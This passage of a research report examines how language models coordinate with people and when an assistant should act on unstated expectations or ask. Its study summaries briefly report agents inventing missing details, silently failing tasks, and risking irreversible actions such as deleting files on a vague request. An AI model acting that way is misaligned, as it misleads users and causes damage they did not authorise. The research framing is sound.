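|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| Qwen models | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.77 |

On many lists, several options are different in some way, so the advice to pick the different one doesn't identify a single answer. Ranking the four properties doesn't fix this, because the same fact can count as more than one of them. For example, Ontario's location counts as uniqueness, which ranks first, because it is the only place in Canada, and as uniqueness complement, which ranks last, because it is the only place not in the United States.

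The four-property prompt made GPT-oss-120B coordinate slightly better with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the model's answers with human ones in the coordinate task, people's normalised agreement rate fell by 0.06 in Amsterdam and 0.66 in Nottingham, compared with 0.54 and 0.87 under the plain prompt. Part of that improvement could come from the model's answers agreeing more with each other.

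The paper describes the prompt about difference, which it calls "saliency", in two ways. The main text describes it as asking for the option most salient to humans, but the wording in the appendix doesn't mention humans. The models' switch to Ontario fits what the appendix wording recommended. So the results don't show which option the models would have chosen if the prompt had asked for the one that stands out most to people, which might have been Florida.

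### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also gave models a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. A nine-by-nine board contains one square for each player and several discs with different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

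The first board given to the models has Blue's square at row 6, column 2, and Orange's at row 6, column 9. Distances are counted in steps along rows and columns.

| Disc (row, column) | Value | Steps from Blue | Steps from Orange | Nearest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Blue |
| 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Blue |
| 1, 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 | Orange |
| 1, 8 | 1 | 11 | 6 | Orange |
| 9, 8 | 2 | 9 | 4 | Orange |

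The five discs can be assigned in 32 ways, and the players avoid disagreement if they both choose the same one. The obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearest player. If both follow it, each earns 6. If Blue claims everything while Orange follows the rule, they disagree about discs worth 6 in total and each loses 1.2, which leaves Blue with 4.8 and Orange with −1.2. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4.

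On this board, greed doesn't pay against someone who follows the rule. It pays surprisingly easily against someone who might not. Suppose the other player will give you a disc of value v with probability p. Claiming it earns you pv − 0.2(1 − p)v on average, while giving it away earns you −0.2pv, because you lose the penalty if the other player was giving it to you. The difference is

v(1.4p − 0.2)

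so you should claim the disc if p is more than one in seven.

The human choices came from a 2020 experiment by Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer, in which 93 university students played ten boards in both positions. Aharon and colleagues matched the students' choices as Orange with various Blue players. The model prompts called the opponent "the other player" without saying it was a person. The models' figures are averages over three levels of reasoning effort.

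| Blue player | Blue's total | Student's total | Together | Value agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 64% |
| Program that claims everything | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 47% |
| Program that follows the nearest-player rule | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 74% |
| GPT-oss-20B, plain prompt | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 61% |
| GPT-oss-20B, greedy prompt | 25.3 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 56% |
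| GPT-oss-20B, cooperative prompt | 29.9 | 18.1 | 48.0 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-120B, plain prompt | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 | 70% |
| GPT-oss-120B, greedy prompt | 27.3 | 31.5 | 58.8 | 69% |
| GPT-oss-120B, cooperative prompt | 29.1 | 32.9 | 62.0 | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the payoffs. The players gain the full value of each disc they agree on and jointly lose 40% of the value of each disc they don't. Two players who both claim everything lose 20.8 each, or 41.6 together, so the discs on all ten boards must be worth 104 in total. If the players agree on a share s of that value, they earn 104(1.4s − 0.4) between them, which you can solve for s.

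This share is the rate at which the model's answers match people's, weighted by the value of the discs. By this measure, GPT-oss-120B matched the students more often than they matched one another, whereas it fell far short of that on the Nottingham lists under the plain prompt. On the board, players can follow a simple rule based on distance, without knowing anything about Florida or Saturday nights. But with only two players to choose from, random assignment would match half the time, and a program that used only distance did better than the model.

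Under the plain prompt, the two models earned the same amount, but the students earned much more with the larger model than with GPT-oss-20B, which got into more disputes.

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made them earn less. They earned no more than 27.3, but could have earned 37.5 by claiming everything, as the program did, because the students assigned 47% of the value to Blue, far above the one-in-seven threshold. Telling the models to maximise the joint payoff brought small gains for both models, though the student earned slightly less with GPT-oss-20B.

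Other instructions changed the smaller model's play much more. The four-property prompt cut the total of a student playing with GPT-oss-20B from 18.8 to 9.6. The "saliency" prompt, which had yet another meaning in this game, told the model to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs they were unlikely to claim. With that advice, GPT-oss-20B's own total fell to 24.3, but the student's rose to 26.4. With GPT-oss-120B, the same advice raised the student's total by only 1.2 and left the model's own almost unchanged.

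## Does it help a model to reason about the other player?

The GPT-oss models' scores at the Bargaining Table were averages over low, medium and high reasoning effort. Aharon and colleagues also compared the three settings at the Bargaining Table and on the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists. Earlier research suggested that people coordinate better when they can think more about the task, so there was some reason to expect more reasoning effort to help.

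### Thinking for longer

More reasoning did not reliably raise agreement on the lists for GPT-oss-20B or GPT-oss-120B, and sometimes lowered it. Aharon and colleagues often found an elaborate argument in the larger model's reasoning that ended with the first option on the list.

Since the models didn't know that the order varied, better reasoning could even have led them to the first option more often.

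The Bargaining Table gives clearer evidence, because the partners were people and there was no first option for the models to default to. The results table shows the share of the discs' value on which model and student agreed, calculated from their payoffs and averaged over the two models.

| Prompt | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Cooperative | 66% | 67% | 66% |
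| Greedy | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| Four properties | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| Anticipate the other player | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Effort made almost no difference, except perhaps under the greedy prompt. Using the larger model instead of the smaller one mattered much more.

The last prompt comes closest to an instruction to reason about the other player. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the smaller model's share from 61% to 63% and the larger model's from 70% to 71%. These small gains may not come from better predictions, because the prompt also included an instruction to prefer discs that the other player was unlikely to claim.

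Reasoning does change how models play some other games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on 144 two-player games in which each player has two options. As the games became more complex, people played the theoretically correct move less often (a correlation of −0.44), and so did most of the models (about −0.4). GPT-oss, the reasoning model, played almost perfectly and declined much less (−0.18), so it played better but less like a person.

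In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), on the other hand, the more advanced reasoning models came closer to human judgments than models that didn't reason. Models and people judged 121 games, for instance on how fair they were, and the models that didn't reason resembled one another more than they resembled people. Reasoning can help a model match people when an answer follows from the rules of a game and people find it too, but the rules of a pure coordination game don't favour any answer.

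### What models write about the other player

Ballestero and colleagues examined the reasoning that their 16 models wrote before answering the 12 open questions. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort each text into one of eight categories, without telling it which model had written the text or which task it came from. The categories included primary salience (what comes to mind first), secondary salience (what would come to the other player's mind), Schelling salience (what is obvious to players trying to coordinate), choosing something obscure, and choosing at random.

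When models just picked an answer, most texts contained no strategy or fell under primary salience. When they tried to match, secondary and Schelling salience were the most common. The kinds of reasoning that could help players match became 68 percentage points more common, but agreement between copies rose by only 14 points. When models tried to differ, they mostly wrote about obscure answers.

The gap between 68 and 14 doesn't mean that most of the reasoning was useless. Agreement was already 58% in the picking task, so it could rise by at most 42 points. A model can also reason carefully about its partner and still give the answer it would have given anyway, such as "rose". The picking prompt didn't mention a partner or ask the model to think, so the judge had little to classify. Seven of the models showed ten or fewer sentences of reasoning across all 600 of their picking answers.

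Comparing different kinds of model is more informative. The first two rows below are averages of the agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues report for each model paired with its copy. The last two rows compare Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with its reasoning version.

| Models | Just picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 reasoning models | 55% | 72% | 24% |
| 5 other models | 66% | 72% | 34% |
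| Phi-4 Reasoning | 59% | 74% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 65% | 28% |

The reasoning models agreed less when picking, but caught up when they were trying to match. This suggests that they responded more to the incentive, although they were no better at matching. The two versions of Phi-4 differ in the same direction, and the reasoning version also matched more often, but this is only one pair.

Reasoning helped more clearly when models were trying to differ. The benefit may be larger than the table shows, because the reasoning group includes Gemma 3 27B, which wrote very little reasoning and nearly always repeated itself. Without Gemma, the group's agreement when trying to differ falls from 24% to 17%.

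### Telling a model that its partner is a person

When Ballestero and colleagues described the partner as "another person" instead of as another language model, agreement between copies rose by only 0.009 in the matching task. The standard error was 0.011, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.01 to a rise of about 0.03.

The change affected the models' written reasoning, which now usually referred to a human partner when it mentioned the partner's identity. Their answers may also have become more like people's, but agreement between copies of a model doesn't measure that.

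When trying to match another model on cars, for example, the models said Toyota 97.8% of the time and Ford 2.1%, so two of their answers matched about 96% of the time. If they had swapped the two when told that the partner was a person, their agreement would still be about 96%, but their match rate with the American participants would double from 23% to 46%, because 47% of those people said Ford and only 23% said Toyota. You could check for such a switch by comparing the models' answers under the "another person" prompt with the human answers already collected.

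GPT-oss-120B's answers fit better with people's answers under Aharon and colleagues' culture prompt, but that prompt changed other things besides making the partner human.

In another version, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that the other player was using an identical copy of it. On average, this had no significant effect on matching or differing, but the models without reasoning became significantly better at differing. In the matching task, the models' written reasoning shifted from secondary salience to Schelling salience. This makes sense because a player who knows that the partner will reason in exactly the same way can look for a good rule without first predicting the partner's pick.

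### Predicting first, then choosing

A model may be able to predict its partner and still not use the prediction. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a coordination game. In each of the game's ten rounds, two players choose between two options. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. Otherwise, neither earns anything.

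People often solve this game by taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so it matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 if it had alternated in step with the program.

When the researchers also asked GPT-4 what the other player would do next, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was watching two other players. GPT-4 had evidently picked up the pattern but wasn't acting on it.

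The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the program's choice before making its own, and it began to alternate from round 5. It matched the program in 8 of 10 rounds as Player 1 but only 3 as Player 2, compared with 5 in each role before. The paper emphasises the improvement, but a single ten-round game in each role is weak evidence either way.

The experiment with people is more convincing. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4, either as it normally plays or instructed to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. When the model predicted first, pairs matched more often, and people scored higher and were more likely to believe the model was human. The estimated effect on matching was 0.33, which would raise a matching rate of 50% to about 58% if it is on the log-odds scale normally used for such results.

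So predicting the other player's move can help, at least when a model has seen that player's earlier moves. The players in Schelling's puzzles have no earlier moves to learn from, and GPT-4's main failing in this game was sticking to its preferred option. The benefit and the failing may not carry over to a single round in which every match is worth the same.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in four cooperative games. Models did well when the right move depended mainly on the state of the game, but had more trouble when they had to consider what their partner believed or intended.

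### Do models expect people to be too rational?

To predict a person, a model also needs a realistic idea of how people think. Researchers often study this with a number-guessing game, in which everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so you should guess 33. If they have all worked that out, you should guess 22, and then 15, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Each step in this reasoning is a level in cognitive hierarchy theory, and in this game each level gives a different answer.

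In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play against opponents described as the groups of people who took part in classic experiments. The models chose numbers closer to the equilibrium than the original participants did. The researchers conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

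This doesn't yet show that models overestimate people, because to win you have to guess well below what a typical person guesses. In one experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, students in groups of 18 chose 29 on average and professionals chose 19. The best guesses would have been about 19 against the students and 13 against the professionals. A model overestimates its opponents only if it guesses lower than the best guess against them.

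By this standard, many models do quite well. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on the game, 50 times with each of three kinds of opponent. The guesses of 21 models depended strongly on the kind of opponent.

| Opponents | Median guess of the 21 models | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| "AI models like you" | 0 | 3.7 |

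A guess of 20 is almost perfect against the students and somewhat too high against the professionals. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller, and most of them guessed about the same whoever they were playing. Kim interprets the pattern in the 21 models as self-awareness. But a model could produce that pattern just by drawing on writing about this famous game, which covers both how people play and what theory prescribes.

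With only two players, the target is a third of the sum of the two guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess, so zero never loses. All five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested also failed to identify this, as do most people.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models with a large dataset of human decisions and found that GPT-4o and other models overestimated how rational people's choices were, both when predicting people and when simulating them. People tend to make the same mistake about one another, so sharing it might even help a model in a coordination game, where each person acts on what they expect of the other. By contrast, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) reports that models in number-guessing games reasoned less deeply than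 people, at levels between 0 and 1.

People adjust to models too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found that people playing for money chose significantly lower numbers against models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. So a person may play 0 because the opponent is a model, while the model plays 20 because the opponent is a person. If the aim were to choose the same number, they would fail to match because each had adjusted to the other, like an American who says "porridge" to a British partner who says "granola".

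### Shared habits or reasoning about the partner?

Models could agree so often because similar training gave them the same habits, or because each predicts what the other will say. If habit were the whole explanation, they should give the same answers whether or not they are trying to match.

On six of the 12 open questions, they kept the same favourite: LeBron James, Toyota, blue, rose, pizza and January. On the other six, the favourite changed from Tokyo to Paris, diabetes to influenza, the triangle to the circle, A to E, 7 to 1, and empathy to honesty. The next table shows how often two answers from the whole pool of models matched, calculated from the five most common answers that Ballestero and colleagues list for each question.

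| Questions | Just picking | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the same favourite | 49% | 62% |
| Six with a new favourite | 22% | 42% |

Habit can't fully explain the gain. Models agreed most where they already had a shared habit, but about three-fifths of the total gain came from questions on which they moved to a new answer. Longer thought alone doesn't explain these moves either. The prompt to differ also told models to think thoroughly, yet E, their most common letter when trying to match, wasn't among their top five when trying to differ.

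Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that agreed more when picking also tended to agree more when matching. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that models from the same family have a consistent style of play in other games, too.

Thinking about the partner can also reduce agreement by moving models away from an answer they already tend to share. When models picked an athlete without trying to match, they said LeBron James 68% of the time, and two answers matched about 48% of the time. When they were trying to match, LeBron James fell to 37% and Lionel Messi rose to 34%, so agreement dropped below 30%.

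The two explanations also overlap, because similar training can give models the same habits of reasoning. About half the models' answers to the letter question were E, which hardly any American participants chose. A model that chooses E, the most common letter in English, may have reasoned well about a partner trained like itself, but that reasoning will fail with a person who says A.

Changing the partner is therefore the best way to separate the explanations. Kim found that many models can adjust to a human opponent in a game whose human results are widely known. But in Cat & Dog, where two codes were equally sensible, most model-written programs relied on their own code even though another developer's agent might use the opposite one. You would expect this if much of the models' success depends on partners who think as they do.

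## What follows for an assistant that must act on unstated expectations?

An AI assistant usually has to match a person's unstated expectations, and the person may not know it is trying to. If you type "book us a table for Friday", the assistant has to fill in many missing details before it can book.

| Left unsaid | A natural guess | How the guess could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which Friday | The next one | You are planning a birthday two weeks away |
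| What time | 7 pm | You live in Madrid, or have small children |
| Who "us" means | You and your partner | You have been messaging three colleagues |
| Which restaurant | One you have liked before | You want somewhere new for an anniversary |
| How much to spend | What you usually spend | Somebody else is paying |
| Whether to pay a deposit | No | Every good restaurant wants one |

Acting on unstated expectations is sometimes very like playing a coordination game. If you write "Friday" rather than "this coming Friday", it's probably because you expect any reader to think of the next one. If the assistant does, the two of you have agreed on a date without discussing it, much as Schelling's respondents agreed on noon.

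But acting on your unstated expectations differs from a coordination game in important ways. You have your own preferences, and if you want to eat at 9 pm, it doesn't help that most people would say 7. People who are trying to match often give up the answer they would have picked for themselves, but you may type a hurried message without thinking about how the assistant will read it. The assistant's job is then closer to the guess task than the coordinate task. Finally, the assistant can ask what you want, while Schelling's two people in New York had no way to contact each other.

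Your silence about the time is also ambiguous. If 7 pm seemed too obvious to mention, the assistant has to find the focal point. If you don't mind, any reasonable time will do. If you haven't thought about it yet, there is no right answer to find, and a question might help you decide.

### When is it worth asking?

Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess is right, L the cost to you of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, which includes the interruption, the delay and the effort of replying. Acting on the guess costs (1 − p)L on average. If your reply settles the matter, asking costs c. The assistant should therefore act if

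(1 − p)L < c

or, put another way, if p is above 1 − c/L.

Suppose that a question costs you one minute and that the assistant is 90% sure of its guess.

| Possible mistake | Cost if wrong | Act only if p is above | Average cost of acting at p = 90% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table indoors instead of outdoors | 1 minute | 0% | 0.1 minutes | Act |
| A time that you can change online | 5 minutes | 80% | 0.5 minutes | Act |
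| A time that three friends have already planned around | 20 minutes | 95% | 2 minutes | Ask |
| A lost deposit at the wrong restaurant | 60 minutes' pay | 98.3% | 6 minutes | Ask |

The same level of confidence can justify acting on one detail and asking about another.

Several details can also justify a question together when none of them would alone. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of each of five details, and a mistake in any of them wastes five minutes. Guessing then wastes an average of 0.25 minutes per detail, or 1.25 minutes for all five. Asking about all five in one message is better if the user can answer it in a minute. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 0.95⁵, or 77%.

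Asking is less attractive if the reply may not help. If a question gets the missing information with probability r, it is worth asking only if r(1 − p)L is more than c. In the example with the three friends, r has to be above one half. "Any preferences for Friday?" might well fall short, while "Is 7 pm all right for the four of you?" probably wouldn't.

The assistant can also make the booking and tell you what it assumed: "I've booked 7 pm, and you can change it free of charge until Thursday." Suppose this takes 0.1 minutes to read, the assumption is wrong 10% of the time, and noticing a mistake early cuts the time you lose from 20 minutes to 5. You then lose 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute if the assistant asks and 2 if it acts silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research for users, separates agents that ask, agents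 that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of having noticed the gap in the request.

### When a model mistakes consistency for agreement

The rule depends on p, which is easy to estimate badly, for example by giving a model the same request many times and counting how often it makes the same choice. Suppose the model books 7 pm in 98 runs out of 100, but only 60% of the users who send such a request want 7 pm. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes, using 98% for p instead of 60% changes the decision.

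| Value used for p | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, the model's agreement with itself | 0.4 minutes | 1 minute | Act |
| 60%, the share of users who want 7 pm | 8 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |

The assistant would save each user a one-minute question but waste eight minutes of their time on average. Real gaps between models' and people's answers can be even larger, as they were when models nearly always named Toyota and most Americans didn't.

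Even an assistant that knew perfectly what people in general want wouldn't always be justified in acting without asking. If it knows nothing about the particular user, its chance of guessing right, p, can't be higher than the share of people who want the most common thing. On the 12 open questions used by Ballestero and colleagues, always giving people's most common answer would still be wrong 51% of the time, so an assistant with that error rate should act only if a mistake is less than about twice as bad as asking a question. At the models' match rate of about 30%, a mistake would have to be less than 1.4 times as bad. These figures are only a rough guide, because the people in the study were trying to match one another's answers, not making requests. A real assistant can often do much better because it knows about the user, such as what they booked last time.

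### Do models ask when they should?

People hand over tasks to save effort, and an assistant that asks about every unstated detail gives much of the work back. *Asking What Matters* (2026) makes this case for programming tasks. Clarifying questions can improve the results considerably, but too many waste the user's effort, and the replies can fill the model's prompt with irrelevant information. The user also may not be able to answer, since someone who asks for a working program doesn't necessarily know which database it should use.

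The case for asking is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Agents now send messages, spend money and delete files, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on a vague request can do irreversible damage. It also suggests that models might be bad at avoiding this because developers mainly train them to answer questions, not to work out when to ask one.

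Most of the evidence suggests that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several earlier tests. In one, ten models consistently tended to do this, and the tendency got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents that lacked a detail they needed to use a piece of software tended to make it up.

Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first encouraged useful questions and depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The second taught the model when to ask and depended on whether the request was ambiguous.

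Another trained agent, in *CLEAT* (2026), asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so a more useful test also includes clear instructions. On that test, the agent made the right decision 84% of the time. Other methods that asked about as often were sometimes much worse at telling vague instructions from clear ones. A decision counted as right if the agent recognised whether something was missing, regardless of whether the missing detail was worth the user's time.

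The software around a model also affects how often it asks the user questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines agents that manage computer systems under incomplete instructions. When these agents didn't act, they either asked a question or silently failed to do the task, and hardly ever refused. One small OpenAI model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own coding program, Codex, as in another program, OpenCode, probably because Codex seems to offer asking the user as an explicit action, like running a command. An assistant could therefore ask too rarely just because its software gives it no easy way to ask.

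### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". Moving the files into a folder also depends on an assumption, but the user can easily move them back. The request is the same in both cases, so p may be the same, but L is far higher for deletion.

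According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Spec told models to state their assumptions as well as ask questions. OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values and says the revision clarifies how models should understand intent and use judgment in unfamiliar situations.

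Anthropic gives similar guidance in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. But it should be especially careful before destructive actions, because pausing to check is usually most worthwhile then.

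Both companies' advice fits the rule well because it makes the decision depend on how serious a mistake would be. But the advice can work only if the model can also estimate reasonably well how likely its interpretation is to be wrong.

### Guessing where a missing hiker went

Telling a model to look for what stands out to people might improve its guesses. Aharon and colleagues tested this on 65 real cases of missing hikers. They gave a model a map centred on the place where the search began, showing trails, roads, streams and contours, and asked it to name the point where searchers would find the hiker. They compared a plain prompt with four that drew attention to how people move and which places stand out. They ran each prompt three times per case and measured how far each guess was from where searchers had found the hiker.

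Across all 65 cases, the best of the four prompts brought the guesses only 11 metres closer on average. The researchers then separated the hikers found at a salient place, such as a trail junction, a stream crossing or a small isolated lake, from those found elsewhere. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the sorting, and GPT-5.5 classified many more places as salient.

| Who sorted the cases | Where searchers found the hiker | Cases | Effect of the best prompt |
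|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Salient place | 36 | 170 metres closer |
| GPT-5.5 | Elsewhere | 29 | About 190 metres farther away |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Salient place | 19 | 203 metres closer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Elsewhere | 46 | About 70 metres farther away |

The losses in the table follow from the gains and the overall average. With GPT-5.5, for example, the other 29 cases must have changed by an average of (65 × 11 − 36 × 170)/29, or about −186 metres.

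The gains are modest, since the average error under GPT-5.5's sorting fell only from 2,580 metres to 2,410. These figures may also slightly overstate the improvement, because they are for the best of four prompts. If the prompt made no difference, a gain as large as the 203-metre one would occur about 2.6% of the time, but with four prompts the chance of at least one such gain could be as high as 10%. The evidence for the 170-metre gain under GPT-5.5's sorting is stronger.

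A bigger problem is that a search team couldn't tell when to use the prompt. The two models sorted the cases using maps that marked the hiker's final location. When given only the map a search team would have, GPT-5.5 classified all 65 cases as having enough salient features to guide a search, and Gemini classified 64 that way. Nearly every landscape has places that stand out, so their presence doesn't show whether a particular hiker went to one.

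The researchers made each map wide enough to include the hiker's final location, which meant a wide map was a clue that the hiker had gone far. This clue helped with every prompt, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but errors would probably be larger in a real search.

A user may not be thinking about the assistant, just as a lost hiker may not be trying to meet anybody. If the user's town has one famous restaurant, prompting the assistant to pick the most salient answer will push it towards that restaurant, whether or not the user had it in mind.

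### Measuring an unwritten rule

Assistants also have to deal with expectations from social norms. If you ask one to split a bill, decline a wedding invitation or chase a late payment, you probably won't explain what counts as rude.

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to measure such norms with the kind of game that this report is about. They define a norm as a shared perception of how appropriate an action is. If you simply ask people what they think, you get their personal opinions. Krupka and Weber instead paid people for giving the same answer as others:

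1. Each person reads about a situation and the actions available in it. In the practice example, someone finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask whose it is, leave it alone or give it to the manager.
2. The person rates each action as very or somewhat socially inappropriate, or somewhat or very socially appropriate.
3. The experimenter picks one action at random, and everybody who gave it the most common rating wins $5 or $10.

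This is a pure coordination game with four options, and the researchers expected the norm to be the focal point. They left out a neutral rating because people might have agreed on the middle of the scale for reasons unrelated to the norm.

They used the method on two versions of a game in which one person, the decider, divides $10 with another. In the giving version, the decider starts with all the money. In the taking version, both people start with $5, and the decider can give money to the other person or take it. The last column is the chance that two raters would agree, calculated from the published percentages. Random ratings would agree 25% of the time.

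| Decider's and other person's final shares | Action | Most common rating | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | Somewhat inappropriate, 51% | 39% |
| $8 and $2 | Take $3 | Very inappropriate, 55% | 46% |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | Somewhat appropriate, 61% | 47% |
| $6 and $4 | Take $1 | Somewhat inappropriate, 46% | 36% |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | Very appropriate, 83% | 71% |
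| $0 and $10 | Give $10 | Very appropriate, 43% | 30% |

People agreed strongly that an even split is appropriate, but they hardly agreed on whether giving everything away is. They also judged the same final shares differently depending on whether the decider had given or taken money. An assistant that considers only the final shares would miss this difference.

The ratings also help predict behaviour. Krupka and Weber explained much of the difference between several versions of the game by assuming that people care about both money and norms. On average, people were willing to give up about $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

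### How well do models predict norms?

Language models predict Americans' average judgments of everyday behaviour very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make scenarios such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate some of these were, from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate the average rating of each. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of them.

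However, the people gave their own ratings rather than estimating the average. Suppose four people rate something 5, 7, 8 and 8. The average is 7, and their ratings miss it by 1 point on average, even if all four know that the average is 7. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings largely reflect what people believe the shared norm to be, but they accept that it would be fairer to give people and models the same task. Paying people to match others' answers, as Krupka and Weber did, would come closer to that.

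A model that is accurate on average can also make large mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, perhaps because people had hymns and scripture in mind while the model's estimate reflected reading a novel. Claude Sonnet 4 underestimated the rating for reading in class by 5.7 points. The models' errors were correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so an assistant can't safely check its guess against another model's.

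Models do much worse at telling societies apart. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average.

All four models underestimated how much societies differ, with estimates that varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary things like talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompts in the local language helped only a little. No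 model's estimates reflected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, with prompts in either English or Arabic.

When Eriksson and colleagues named no country, the models' own estimates for the United States were the closest match to their answers in three cases out of four, and the second closest in the other. But the answers weren't especially close to those Americans had given. An assistant that doesn't know where its user lives may therefore rely on its estimate of how Americans would answer, which isn't quite right even for American users.

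Models may also misjudge how people will react to a breach. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models predicted that people would punish norm-breakers more than they do, and the models' answers varied less than people's. Open models also overestimated how often observers would feel angry. An assistant with this bias would set L too high and might ask its user needless questions about slips that nobody would mind.

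### What people expect an AI to choose

The user also guesses what the assistant will do if left to itself. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how accurate such guesses are. In the study, 300 Americans made nine choices involving money, then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen for a busy user in the same situations. They weren't told that the chatbot was GPT-4o, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice.

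| Situation | People's choice | People's prediction of the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often they cooperate when betrayal pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine situations, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also expected the AI to share their own tastes. A participant who gave away 10 more tokens than another typically expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. People make a similar mistake about other people. Participants with more experience of AI tools were no better at predicting the AI's choices. Newer models may choose differently from GPT-4o, but even if they become more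 like the average person, people could still wrongly expect a model to share their own tastes, because one choice can't suit everybody.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how it can make people delegate too much. Suppose the AI does what is best for the average person, your ideal choice is 1.5 units away from that, and your loss is the square of the distance between your ideal and the choice made. Your loss from delegating is then 1.5² = 2.25. But if you expect the AI to move 40% of the way towards your ideal, you anticipate a loss of only (0.6 × 1.5)² = 0.81. If making a rough choice yourself would mean a loss of 1, and the effort of studying the details would be equivalent to a loss of more than 0.81, you will delegate and lose at least 1.25 more than necessary.

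The same mistake could explain why some requests are short. Someone who always eats at 9 pm may leave the time out of a request for a dinner reservation because 9 pm seems obvious to them. An assistant that takes the omission to mean they want the most common time will book a table for 7 pm.

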